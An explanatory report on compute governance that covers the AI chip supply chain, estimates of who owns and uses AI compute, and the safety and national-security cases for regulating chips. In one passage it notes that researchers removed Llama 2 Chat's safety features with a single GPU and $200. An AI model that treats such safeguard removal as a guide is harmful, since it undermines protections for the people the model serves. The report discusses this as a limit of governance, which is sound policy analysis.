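# Why AI governance proposals target chips and cloud computing

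## How AI chips are made, owned and rented

Compute governance means using the chips that AI runs on as a tool of AI policy. Some proposals would have governments license the export of advanced chips, or have data-centre operators check who their customers are. Others would attach legal duties to any AI system whose development took more than a set amount of computing, or have states count one another's chips under a treaty. Almost all of these proposals rely on the fact that very few companies can make advanced AI chips and a small group of companies owns most of them.

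*Compute* is the computing power used to build or run AI and, by extension, the chips that supply it. *Training* builds a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both are measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, the field's standard reference chip, can do roughly a thousand trillion of these a second at 16-bit precision. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed in practice, 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which some laws begin to apply, would take about 8,000 H100s a year.

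Regulators take an interest in the AI chip industry because a chip passes through several *chokepoints* before a customer can use it. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few providers that whoever controls them can monitor or cut off everyone downstream. Nvidia's B300, which went on sale in 2025, is a convenient example.

### Design

Nvidia designs the B300 but does not make it. Its engineers arrange some 200 billion transistors so that the chip can multiply large grids of numbers in parallel, which is most of the computation a neural network needs. They produce a set of files that describe the design. Nvidia chips make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who holds them. AMD sells competing chips to the same customers. Google and Amazon have their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium, and Huawei designs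 the Ascend in China.

Newcomers have done better in chip design than in the manufacturing stages that follow. Design takes expensive engineers and several years, but no factory. Nvidia's main defence is its software, because programmers have built on its CUDA platform since 2007 and moving their code to another chip takes work. Google and Amazon can avoid this problem because they are their own biggest customers and can rewrite their own code. According to Epoch's reading of disclosures from Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, Google spent about $12 billion to $13 billion on them in 2025.

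### Lithography and the foundry

Nvidia sends its design files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, of Taiwan, makes the B300. The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, and etch away or add material according to where the light fell. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns, so TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for the finest layers. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, sells machines that print with EUV light.

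EUV light is hard to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. To produce it, a laser strikes tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into plasma. ASML and its suppliers, including the German optics firm Zeiss, needed around two decades to make this reliable enough for a factory. Nikon and Canon, which once led the lithography business, never brought an EUV machine to market. A single EUV machine costs well over $100 million. In the third quarter of 2025, ASML sold 66 new lithography machines of all types, not just EUV. About €2 billion of its €7.5 billion in sales that quarter came from servicing machines that customers already had, so a chipmaker still depends on ASML long after delivery.

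TSMC, the next bottleneck, has about 90% of the world's fabrication at advanced nodes, by Epoch AI's estimate. (A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Names such as 5nm and 3nm once referred to a physical length but are now mostly labels.) Other figures for TSMC's share are lower because they cover broader markets, so the 90% figure is the one to use for AI chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC at 5.4%, but that market includes the older processes used to make display drivers and power chips. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) forecast a 44% share for 2026, using a definition that also includes companies that manufacture their own designs.

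A leading-edge factory costs something like $20 billion, which rules out most would-be entrants. Samsung and Intel can afford one but have struggled with yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and this better explains why TSMC's position has lasted. If a process had a thousand steps and each step spoiled one chip in a thousand, only about 37% of the chips would work. Engineers raise yield by running many wafers, tracing defects and adjusting machines. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge that stays in the habits of the people at that factory and can't be read off a blueprint. The foundry with the most orders runs the most wafers, so it tends to learn fastest.

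Reaching the market early with 2nm chips has not helped Intel or Samsung much. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that both had 2nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. But Samsung's share of foundry revenue slipped in the next quarter, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* still listed better 2nm yield as Samsung's major target. Intel is not among TrendForce's ten largest foundries. Lapedus, in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*, expected Intel to lose money on foundry work for the foreseeable future, though he also mentioned reports that it may have won some business from Apple and Nvidia.

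TSMC kept 58.7% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to Park (2026, *TSMC's Third-Quarter Net Profit Rises 68.7%*). People in the supply chain told Chen (2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*) that the company had become more explicit about its bargaining power on that quarter's earnings call.

### Memory and packaging

A processor as fast as the B300 would spend much of its time waiting for data if it used ordinary memory. Chipmakers shorten the wait with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200.

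Three companies make HBM. In the second quarter of 2026 SK hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. A year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, and the ranking may since have changed again. The broker Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung took $8.7 billion in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and SK hynix $7.6 billion, according to Kwon's *Samsung Forecast to Overtake SK hynix in Third-Quarter HBM Revenue* (2026). A delay at SK hynix may have contributed. The company had trouble aligning the data signals in HBM4, the newest generation, which held up customers' approval and pushed volume production back to the third quarter. If the market leader can lose months to such a problem, a newcomer would face greater difficulty. The Chinese firm CXMT had 10% of the wider market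 for DRAM, the type of memory chip that goes into HBM stacks, in the second quarter of 2026, but SK hynix, Samsung and Micron accounted for the whole HBM market.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. The four largest US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, and by the end of 2025 it made up around two-thirds of component cost. All three HBM suppliers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

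Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one working chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon full of very fine wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. In Epoch AI's model of the production schedule, TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it with the memory about eight weeks before.

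A shortage of packaging capacity held back the whole industry in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then quickly expanded its capacity from about 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to between 65,000 and 75,000 a year later, and Zeng reported a target of 125,000. Some orders have also spilled over to specialist packaging firms, and SemiMedia names ASE and SPIL as the main beneficiaries. Packaging is therefore slightly less concentrated than fabrication, although TSMC still does most of it for the leading chips.

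AI takes a different share of the world supply of each of the three components. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took most of the other wafers. An AI company short of wafers could outbid a phone maker for them, but one short of memory or packaging had to wait for new capacity. Wafers are getting harder to obtain too. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3nm, and TrendForce reported that TSMC's 5nm-class and 3nm lines had no free capacity by the second quarter of 2026.

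### What in-house chips change

Google and Amazon began designing chips partly to depend less on Nvidia, and this has worked for Google at least. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to the TPUs it designed. Broadcom also plans to sell TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design AI chips, but Epoch AI lists TSMC as the maker and packager for all four. Nvidia's current chips use a TSMC process in the 5nm family. Google's sixth-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 use 5nm, while Google's seventh-generation TPU and AMD's MI350 use 3nm. When Google builds a TPU instead of buying an Nvidia B300, TSMC still makes the chip. The rival designs also compete for the same packaging lines and memory stacks. One industry analyst cited by Epoch AI says TPU shortages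 have forced Google to keep buying Nvidia chips in large quantities.

### Servers, data centres and rental

The finished B300 goes to a server maker such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell or Supermicro, which mounts it on a board with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Large customers mostly buy whole racks of 72 chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of the preceding model, the GB200, typically cost less than $50,000 per chip including networking, or at most about $3.6 million in total. Assembly takes skill, especially in cooling, but many more companies can do it than can make the chip. This stage also matters for tracing chips because Nvidia's first customer is often the assembler, and Nvidia books its revenue when the assembler takes delivery, before the hardware reaches the company that will run it.

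The rack then needs a building and a lot of electricity. A B300 can draw 1,400 watts, or roughly 2,260 watts including its share of the server and network but not the building's cooling. CoreWeave, which does little except rent out AI chips, had 850 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. In the spring of that year, CoreWeave took about three months to start earning money from delivered hardware, but by the end of the year it took only weeks. The cost keeps most companies out of this stage. In 2025, Microsoft's capital spending was roughly $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, though not all of that went on AI.

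Most AI developers rent time on servers instead of buying them, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service. Three companies dominate the rental market. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each. These figures cover every kind of cloud service, from web hosting to databases, so they are only a rough guide to AI. The top three's combined share has barely changed in recent years. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61% in 2023 and 63% in 2025, and it was 61% again in 2026. The market grew by 55% in a year, to $168 billion a quarter.

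### Who owns the chips

Industry analysts call the few companies that own very large data centres *hyperscalers*. The five biggest are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that together they held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Another Epoch AI figure for their share is about two-thirds, up from around 60%. Both show the share rising, but they differ by a few percentage points, so such figures are only approximate.

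No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI infers who owns them, mostly from financial data. It divides chip companies' reported revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold. Splitting Nvidia's output among its customers is harder. Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its four or five largest buyers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not each buyer's share, so Epoch relies on financial analysts for those figures. Microsoft, for example, accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up 88% of that total, so Microsoft's share of the data-centre business works out to around 21%.

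Epoch then checks these shares against the buyers' own accounts. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If Meta's percentage had stayed constant, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025, even though Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch raised the figure to about 13%. Epoch also allows for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips than their spending suggests.

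The last step is to convert chip counts to a common unit, since a million TPUs and a million B300s provide different amounts of computing. Epoch AI uses H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, so it works better for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed, than for inference.

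Epoch AI estimated the size of CoreWeave's chip fleet from the electrical capacity the company discloses, then used revenue as an independent check. It calculated that renting out a fleet of that size should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The method looks sound for companies that disclose this much information, but the hyperscalers do not.

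The count omits some chips and assigns others to the wrong owner. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which belongs to no customer yet. Chips that have left Nvidia may sit for weeks or months at an assembler or in a hall without power. Chips smuggled into China may appear under the name of an Asian server maker or small cloud company; Epoch estimates their number separately, with a very wide range. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute falls under "other", which nobody has fully broken down. This category probably consists largely of *neoclouds*, smaller companies similar to CoreWeave, some of which build for national governments that want their own computing capacity. The data also show who owns the chips but not where they are, which is a serious gap for any policy that depends on borders.

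The supply chain is more concentrated at some stages than at others. A chipmaker that ASML refused could not buy an EUV machine from anyone else. A designer that TSMC turned away could try Samsung or Intel, but would get fewer working chips per wafer. Memory buyers can bargain with three suppliers, though that helps little in a year when all three have sold out. Customers who only want computing time can choose among a few giant owners and dozens of small ones. Governments also differ in which of these companies they can command directly. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and the third memory maker and all five hyperscalers are American.

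### Owners and users

The companies best known for AI own hardly any of this hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic chiefly from Amazon and Google. When a lab rents, Epoch AI's ownership figures credit the chips to the landlord. A separate set of estimates, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), covers what five leading developers were actually using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

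| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is the easiest to reconstruct, because the company has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips. The figures also depend on whether a lab's compute includes the chips that run its models for cloud customers. Customers can reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and the lab may not control the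 chips used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* follows the companies' own accounting on this question. Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for it and booked a fifth of the revenue.

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. By then the chip companies had sold roughly 20 million. If installation takes three months, perhaps 16 million of those were running, and the five developers had a little under 40% of working AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also puts the share at "less than half" and describes its estimates as tentative. The estimates depend on the installation time. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the five had about half.

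Hyperscalers hold much of the remainder. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and says that around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own Gemini models. Meta owns about a tenth, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that half of its chips were used to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Other users include second-tier model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and people working on images, biology or robots. Within the labs, too, large training runs use a minority of the compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

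The distinction between companies that own chips and companies that use them is starting to weaken. SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI, now rents all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of a second one to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic has also been planning to buy its own TPUs. The two largest tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic, are growing faster than the market. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In a naive illustration from Epoch AI, if the two companies together started with a fifth of the world's compute and kept up that difference in growth, they would use about 80% of it within five years. Well before then, they could grow only as fast as the industry produced new chips.

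## The safety case: chips can be detected, withheld and counted

A government that wants to prevent the development of dangerous AI systems could try to regulate data, algorithms, researchers or chips. The safety case for compute governance is that chips are the easiest of these to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument its standard form. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would cover. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for the research group GovAI, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion on this point "healthy" and add that not every author endorses every idea in the paper.

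### Where the idea came from

The idea is about six years older than the paper. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most accounts of AI mentioned computing power only as something that had grown. Hwang examined who makes the chips and where, and concluded that hardware was more centralised than software and data, and easier to monitor and regulate. Hwang also warned that this might not last. Methods that learn from fewer examples could reduce the need for computing power, and worries about access to chips might push researchers to find such methods.

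Two months later, in May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an early and influential set of measurements of training compute. Where a paper described its model in enough detail, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of utilisation, usually 33%. They tried both methods on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current boom in 2012 and was trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. The two estimates were within 10% of each other. Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used for the largest results had been growing about tenfold a year. They wrote that data and new algorithms were hard to track, but compute was "unusually quantifiable". They did not propose to regulate it. A later addendum recommended more money for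 academic research.

Governments soon began to act on compute. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, an executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues were therefore partly describing existing practice, and they prescribed no particular policy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) go much further. They want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt work on the most capable AI systems worldwide, which would rely heavily on controls over specialised chips.

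### Why compute, and why before release

The argument works only if compute has a large effect on what an AI system can do. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. That is about 28 doublings, or one every six months. The computing that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, so cheaper chips explain only five or six of those doublings. Most of the rest came from developers buying more chips, which they kept doing because the results kept improving. Research on *scaling laws* found that a model's error on its training task, such as predicting the next word, falls smoothly as compute rises. These laws are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can appear suddenly.

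In most industries, regulation applies when a product goes on sale. Sastry and colleagues expect AI rules to work this way too, but think they would come too late for the worst risks. A single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips to run, so inspectors could not expect to find every copy. Someone could also steal the model and run it in a country that ignores the rules. And some harms don't require wide use. If a model can design a new pathogen, one small deployment or internal use at the company that built it is enough. To train a model, however, a developer still needs a large and conspicuous set of chips.

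### Four properties

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute practical to govern.

Large training runs are *detectable* because of their size. Each one takes thousands of chips, joined by fast networks, in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. The owner needs permits and a grid connection, and may spend billions of dollars on construction. An algorithm or a dataset, by contrast, can fit on an ordinary hard drive. An owner could still hide chips underground or inside another industrial plant. Most large data centres also hold ordinary servers, so finding the building does not show what its owner is computing.

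*Excludability* means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one customer's work also can't do another's. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A developer also can't get back a stolen copy of a model's parameters, whereas a cloud company can cut off intruders it finds using its chips.

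*Quantifiability* is the ability to measure compute in agreed units. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Skilled people are much harder to measure, since citation counts favour older researchers and differ between fields. Controlling researchers directly would also conflict with their rights to privacy and free association. Researchers can, however, withhold their own labour. Google gave up a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, after its employees protested.

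*Supply chain concentration* means that chip production depends on a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and the memory makers. According to Sastry and colleagues, this strengthens the other three properties, because a regulator can start counting chips and cut off supply at a few factories. They also stress that supply is inelastic, so a buyer that loses access can't quickly find a replacement.

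They rate compute, the other inputs and the finished model as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

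These ratings are the authors' judgements, not the result of a scoring method, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by a step. Trained models also score high on concentration because few companies can build the best ones, which gives some support to people who would rather regulate those companies directly. Still, the ratings would have to change a lot to put another input ahead of compute.

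### What a run of 10²⁶ FLOP looks like from outside

A worked example shows how much detectability depends on scale. Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days on H100-class chips. The number of chips needed is

N = C / (s × u × t)

where C is the total number of operations, s is the chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed achieved in practice, and t is the time in seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, each H100 completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in the 7.8 million seconds of 90 days. Dividing 10²⁶ by that gives roughly 32,000 chips.

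Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and uses 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. So 32,000 chips would draw about 41 megawatts, not counting storage, cooling and the network between servers. That is around 5% of the city of San Diego's average electricity demand.

Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The 41-megawatt example is well above that threshold.

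Outsiders can also estimate a site's size fairly well. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared three estimates for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. The company's own filing implied at least 830 megawatts for its servers, the visible cooling equipment suggested about 850, and the power supply about 900. Estimates for Chinese sites may be less certain. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the figure for Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia from 184 to 170 megawatts, and its computing capacity from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. A 10% error would matter little to a regulator who only wants to know whether a site could handle a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which Horinger could finish in about five weeks.

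The example is small by the standards of late 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at about 1,037 megawatts, 25 times the example's power. Colossus 2 draws less power, at 946 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* calls it the world's largest, apparently by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts that capacity at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If the owner could use the whole site for one job at 40% utilisation, the example's 90-day run would take less than three days.

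A developer could make the run much harder to detect by spreading it over a year. It would then need only about 8,000 H100s, which would draw about 10 megawatts, at the edge of what satellites can reliably detect. Newer chips also reduce the power needed. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the original 90-day run would need only about 27 megawatts on its hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, partly for this reason. It cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and a developer could hide part of a run in many of them.

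The developer could also split the work among many small sites, although this makes training less efficient. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity records could reveal such sites. Even a group of 16 H100-class chips uses about twenty times as much power as a typical household, too much to hide in an ordinary home. A careless operator in a commercial building would also stand out, because the chips run day and night. If the operator were more careful, the records could only narrow the list of buildings for inspectors to visit.

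Chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a location. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but had located the sites of only about 15% of them. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better.

### What governments could do with this

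Sastry and colleagues group the possible policies under visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI and on what scale. One policy would be a chip registry, in which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced AI chip and auditors would check those reports against the chips that owners hold. Hardly anyone could make such chips in secret, so the registry could begin with nearly complete production figures. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to remove, and the paper says nobody has settled how to add one cheaply. A registry would also show who holds a chip but not who rents it, so the paper suggests that cloud companies report very large computing jobs as well.

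Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) uses as its example the US National AI Research Resource, then a pilot programme giving researchers access to public computing. A government could use a scheme like this to support work on public health, clean energy or defences against AI misuse.

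Sastry and colleagues also discuss a far more ambitious version, a "compute reserve". One or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market price and release them at a chosen pace. At a review every six months, for instance, officials might fill only half of each order because society was not keeping up with AI progress. The reserve would probably push up prices, and its chips would lose value before they were released. It would also give officials an unusual amount of power over a whole technology, and Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have that power.

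Enforcement means stopping people from breaking the rules, or responding when they do. Chip design could help prevent violations because large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A manufacturer could design chips that communicate at full speed only within a small approved group and very slowly with everything else. Customers could still use them to run many finished models, but would struggle to combine enough of them to train a large one. Governments could then allow some chip sales that they would otherwise ban.

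No such chips existed when Heim and colleagues described the idea in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more broadly that policies involving hardware controls tend to assume the technology will work without demonstrating it. This objection applies most strongly to enforcement through the chip itself. It applies less to a registry, which depends mainly on reporting and inspection, or to public research computing, which needs no new kind of chip.

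### A short list of companies

Another argument for regulating hardware is that it is easier to administer. The regulator can start with TSMC, three memory makers and the five hyperscalers, rather than having to find every AI developer, including those that would rather stay hidden. These companies already keep detailed records and have a lot to lose by breaking the law. One rule for a chipmaker can also affect all its customers, so the regulator does not have to deal with each of them separately.

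Sastry and colleagues compare this with controls on nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making an AI chip have only one.

A narrow rule would also not affect most computing. The authors estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Cost would also keep small developers outside the rule. At the price the authors assumed in 2024, $5.60 an hour for each H100, the 90-day run in the example would cost about $390 million, far more than a university laboratory or a hobbyist could spend.

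These savings depend on a high threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, more organisations can build one, and enforcement becomes more expensive. Even now, more than a quarter of AI compute belongs to companies and other owners outside the hyperscalers. These owners are far more numerous, and a regulator that ignored them would leave an obvious gap.

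Concentration also creates a risk that a state or company will shut others out. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the argument "cuts two ways", because a resource that is easy to meter and withhold also makes it easy to exclude others. The same controls would be equally convenient for a regulator with good or bad intentions.

### What the authors concede

Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance can't cover every dangerous model. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, under a thousandth of the run in the example. A high threshold would miss a harmful biological model of that size, while a threshold low enough to include it would also cover many harmless projects. They think the approach best suits risks from a few very large, general models.

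Developers and users can also change a model cheaply after training. Researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200. They could do this because Meta had published the model's parameters.

The comparison between AI chips and uranium is also limited here. Uranium enrichment and AI training are both slow, costly processes that depend on a scarce physical input, so inspectors have somewhere to look. But someone with a published bomb design still needs uranium to build the bomb, while a published model can be used straight away by anyone with enough chips to run it, which is far fewer than its developer needed. Chips are also harder than uranium to detect at a border because they are not radioactive.

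The authors also worry that a badly designed system could do harm. A regulator's records of every large training run would attract spies and commercial rivals. Monitoring could expose private information, and central control over compute could help an oppressive government or a company with influence over the regulator. The authors recommend leaving consumer hardware alone, reviewing the rules at least once a year, and saving the strictest controls for harms so large that no later penalty could make up for them. They describe many of their enforcement ideas as directions for research that are not ready for use.

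Sastry and colleagues also concede that controls on any given level of AI capability weaken each year, because better algorithms and chips reduce the compute needed to reach it. Controls on the most advanced models need not weaken in this way as long as extra compute keeps improving performance. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the biggest training runs may become easier to spot even as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP becomes easier to hide. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may delay the spread of a dangerous capability more than prevent it. They propose that governments use the delay to prepare, for example by giving large amounts of compute to work on defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

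## The national security case: keeping advanced chips from rivals

The United States wrote most of the law that now governs AI chips to keep advanced chips away from China, and that law has little to do with preventing accidents or misuse. Denying chips to a rival and regulating AI for safety both depend on a few companies that governments can command, but the two policies would treat the same customer differently. A safety regulator would want to know what a Chinese laboratory planned to train, and might let a careful one buy chips. Under a policy of denial, even a careful Chinese laboratory gets no chips, while a careless American competitor can buy as many as it can afford.

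### What denial is supposed to achieve

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes one of the most detailed cases for denying China advanced chips. He worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden and then at the State Department in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, McGuire argued that the US lead in AI rests on computing power alone, and that China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. If he is right, chips are the only input that the United States could withhold to much effect.

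Because the largest training runs keep growing, a country with a fixed stock of chips soon falls behind. Chips also limit how many copies of a model a country can run. Suppose one copy of a large model occupies 32 chips. A country with a million H100-class chips could run about 31,000 copies at once, while a country with 50,000 could run only about 1,600 copies of the same model. A good Chinese model therefore does not refute the case for denying China advanced chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the American advantage lies in total compute, not in the quality of the best model. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

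The United States and its allies also control the stages of production that China would need to make up the shortage. McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025 and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei plans to compensate by making more chips, so McGuire assumed that it would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be only about 5% of that of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. With production figures closer to the public estimates, the shares were under 3% and about 1%.

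These forecasts depend on the companies' own plans and on guesses about how many chips Huawei can make, and they leave out other Chinese designers. But the gap is so wide that even large errors would not close it. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei even lower, at under 1% of the computing capacity that its US competitors produce.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, linked advanced chips to China's military power in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which set out the official reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese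 citizens. Its most specific example was two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which a Chinese military university had built with American processors and which US officials believed were used in nuclear weapons work. That finding dates from 2015 and is about physical simulation, so it supports controls on supercomputers more directly than controls on AI.

Since then, it has become easier to link advanced chips to cyber power. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency and several large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. If AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses, a state that can run many of them has an advantage over one that can run few.

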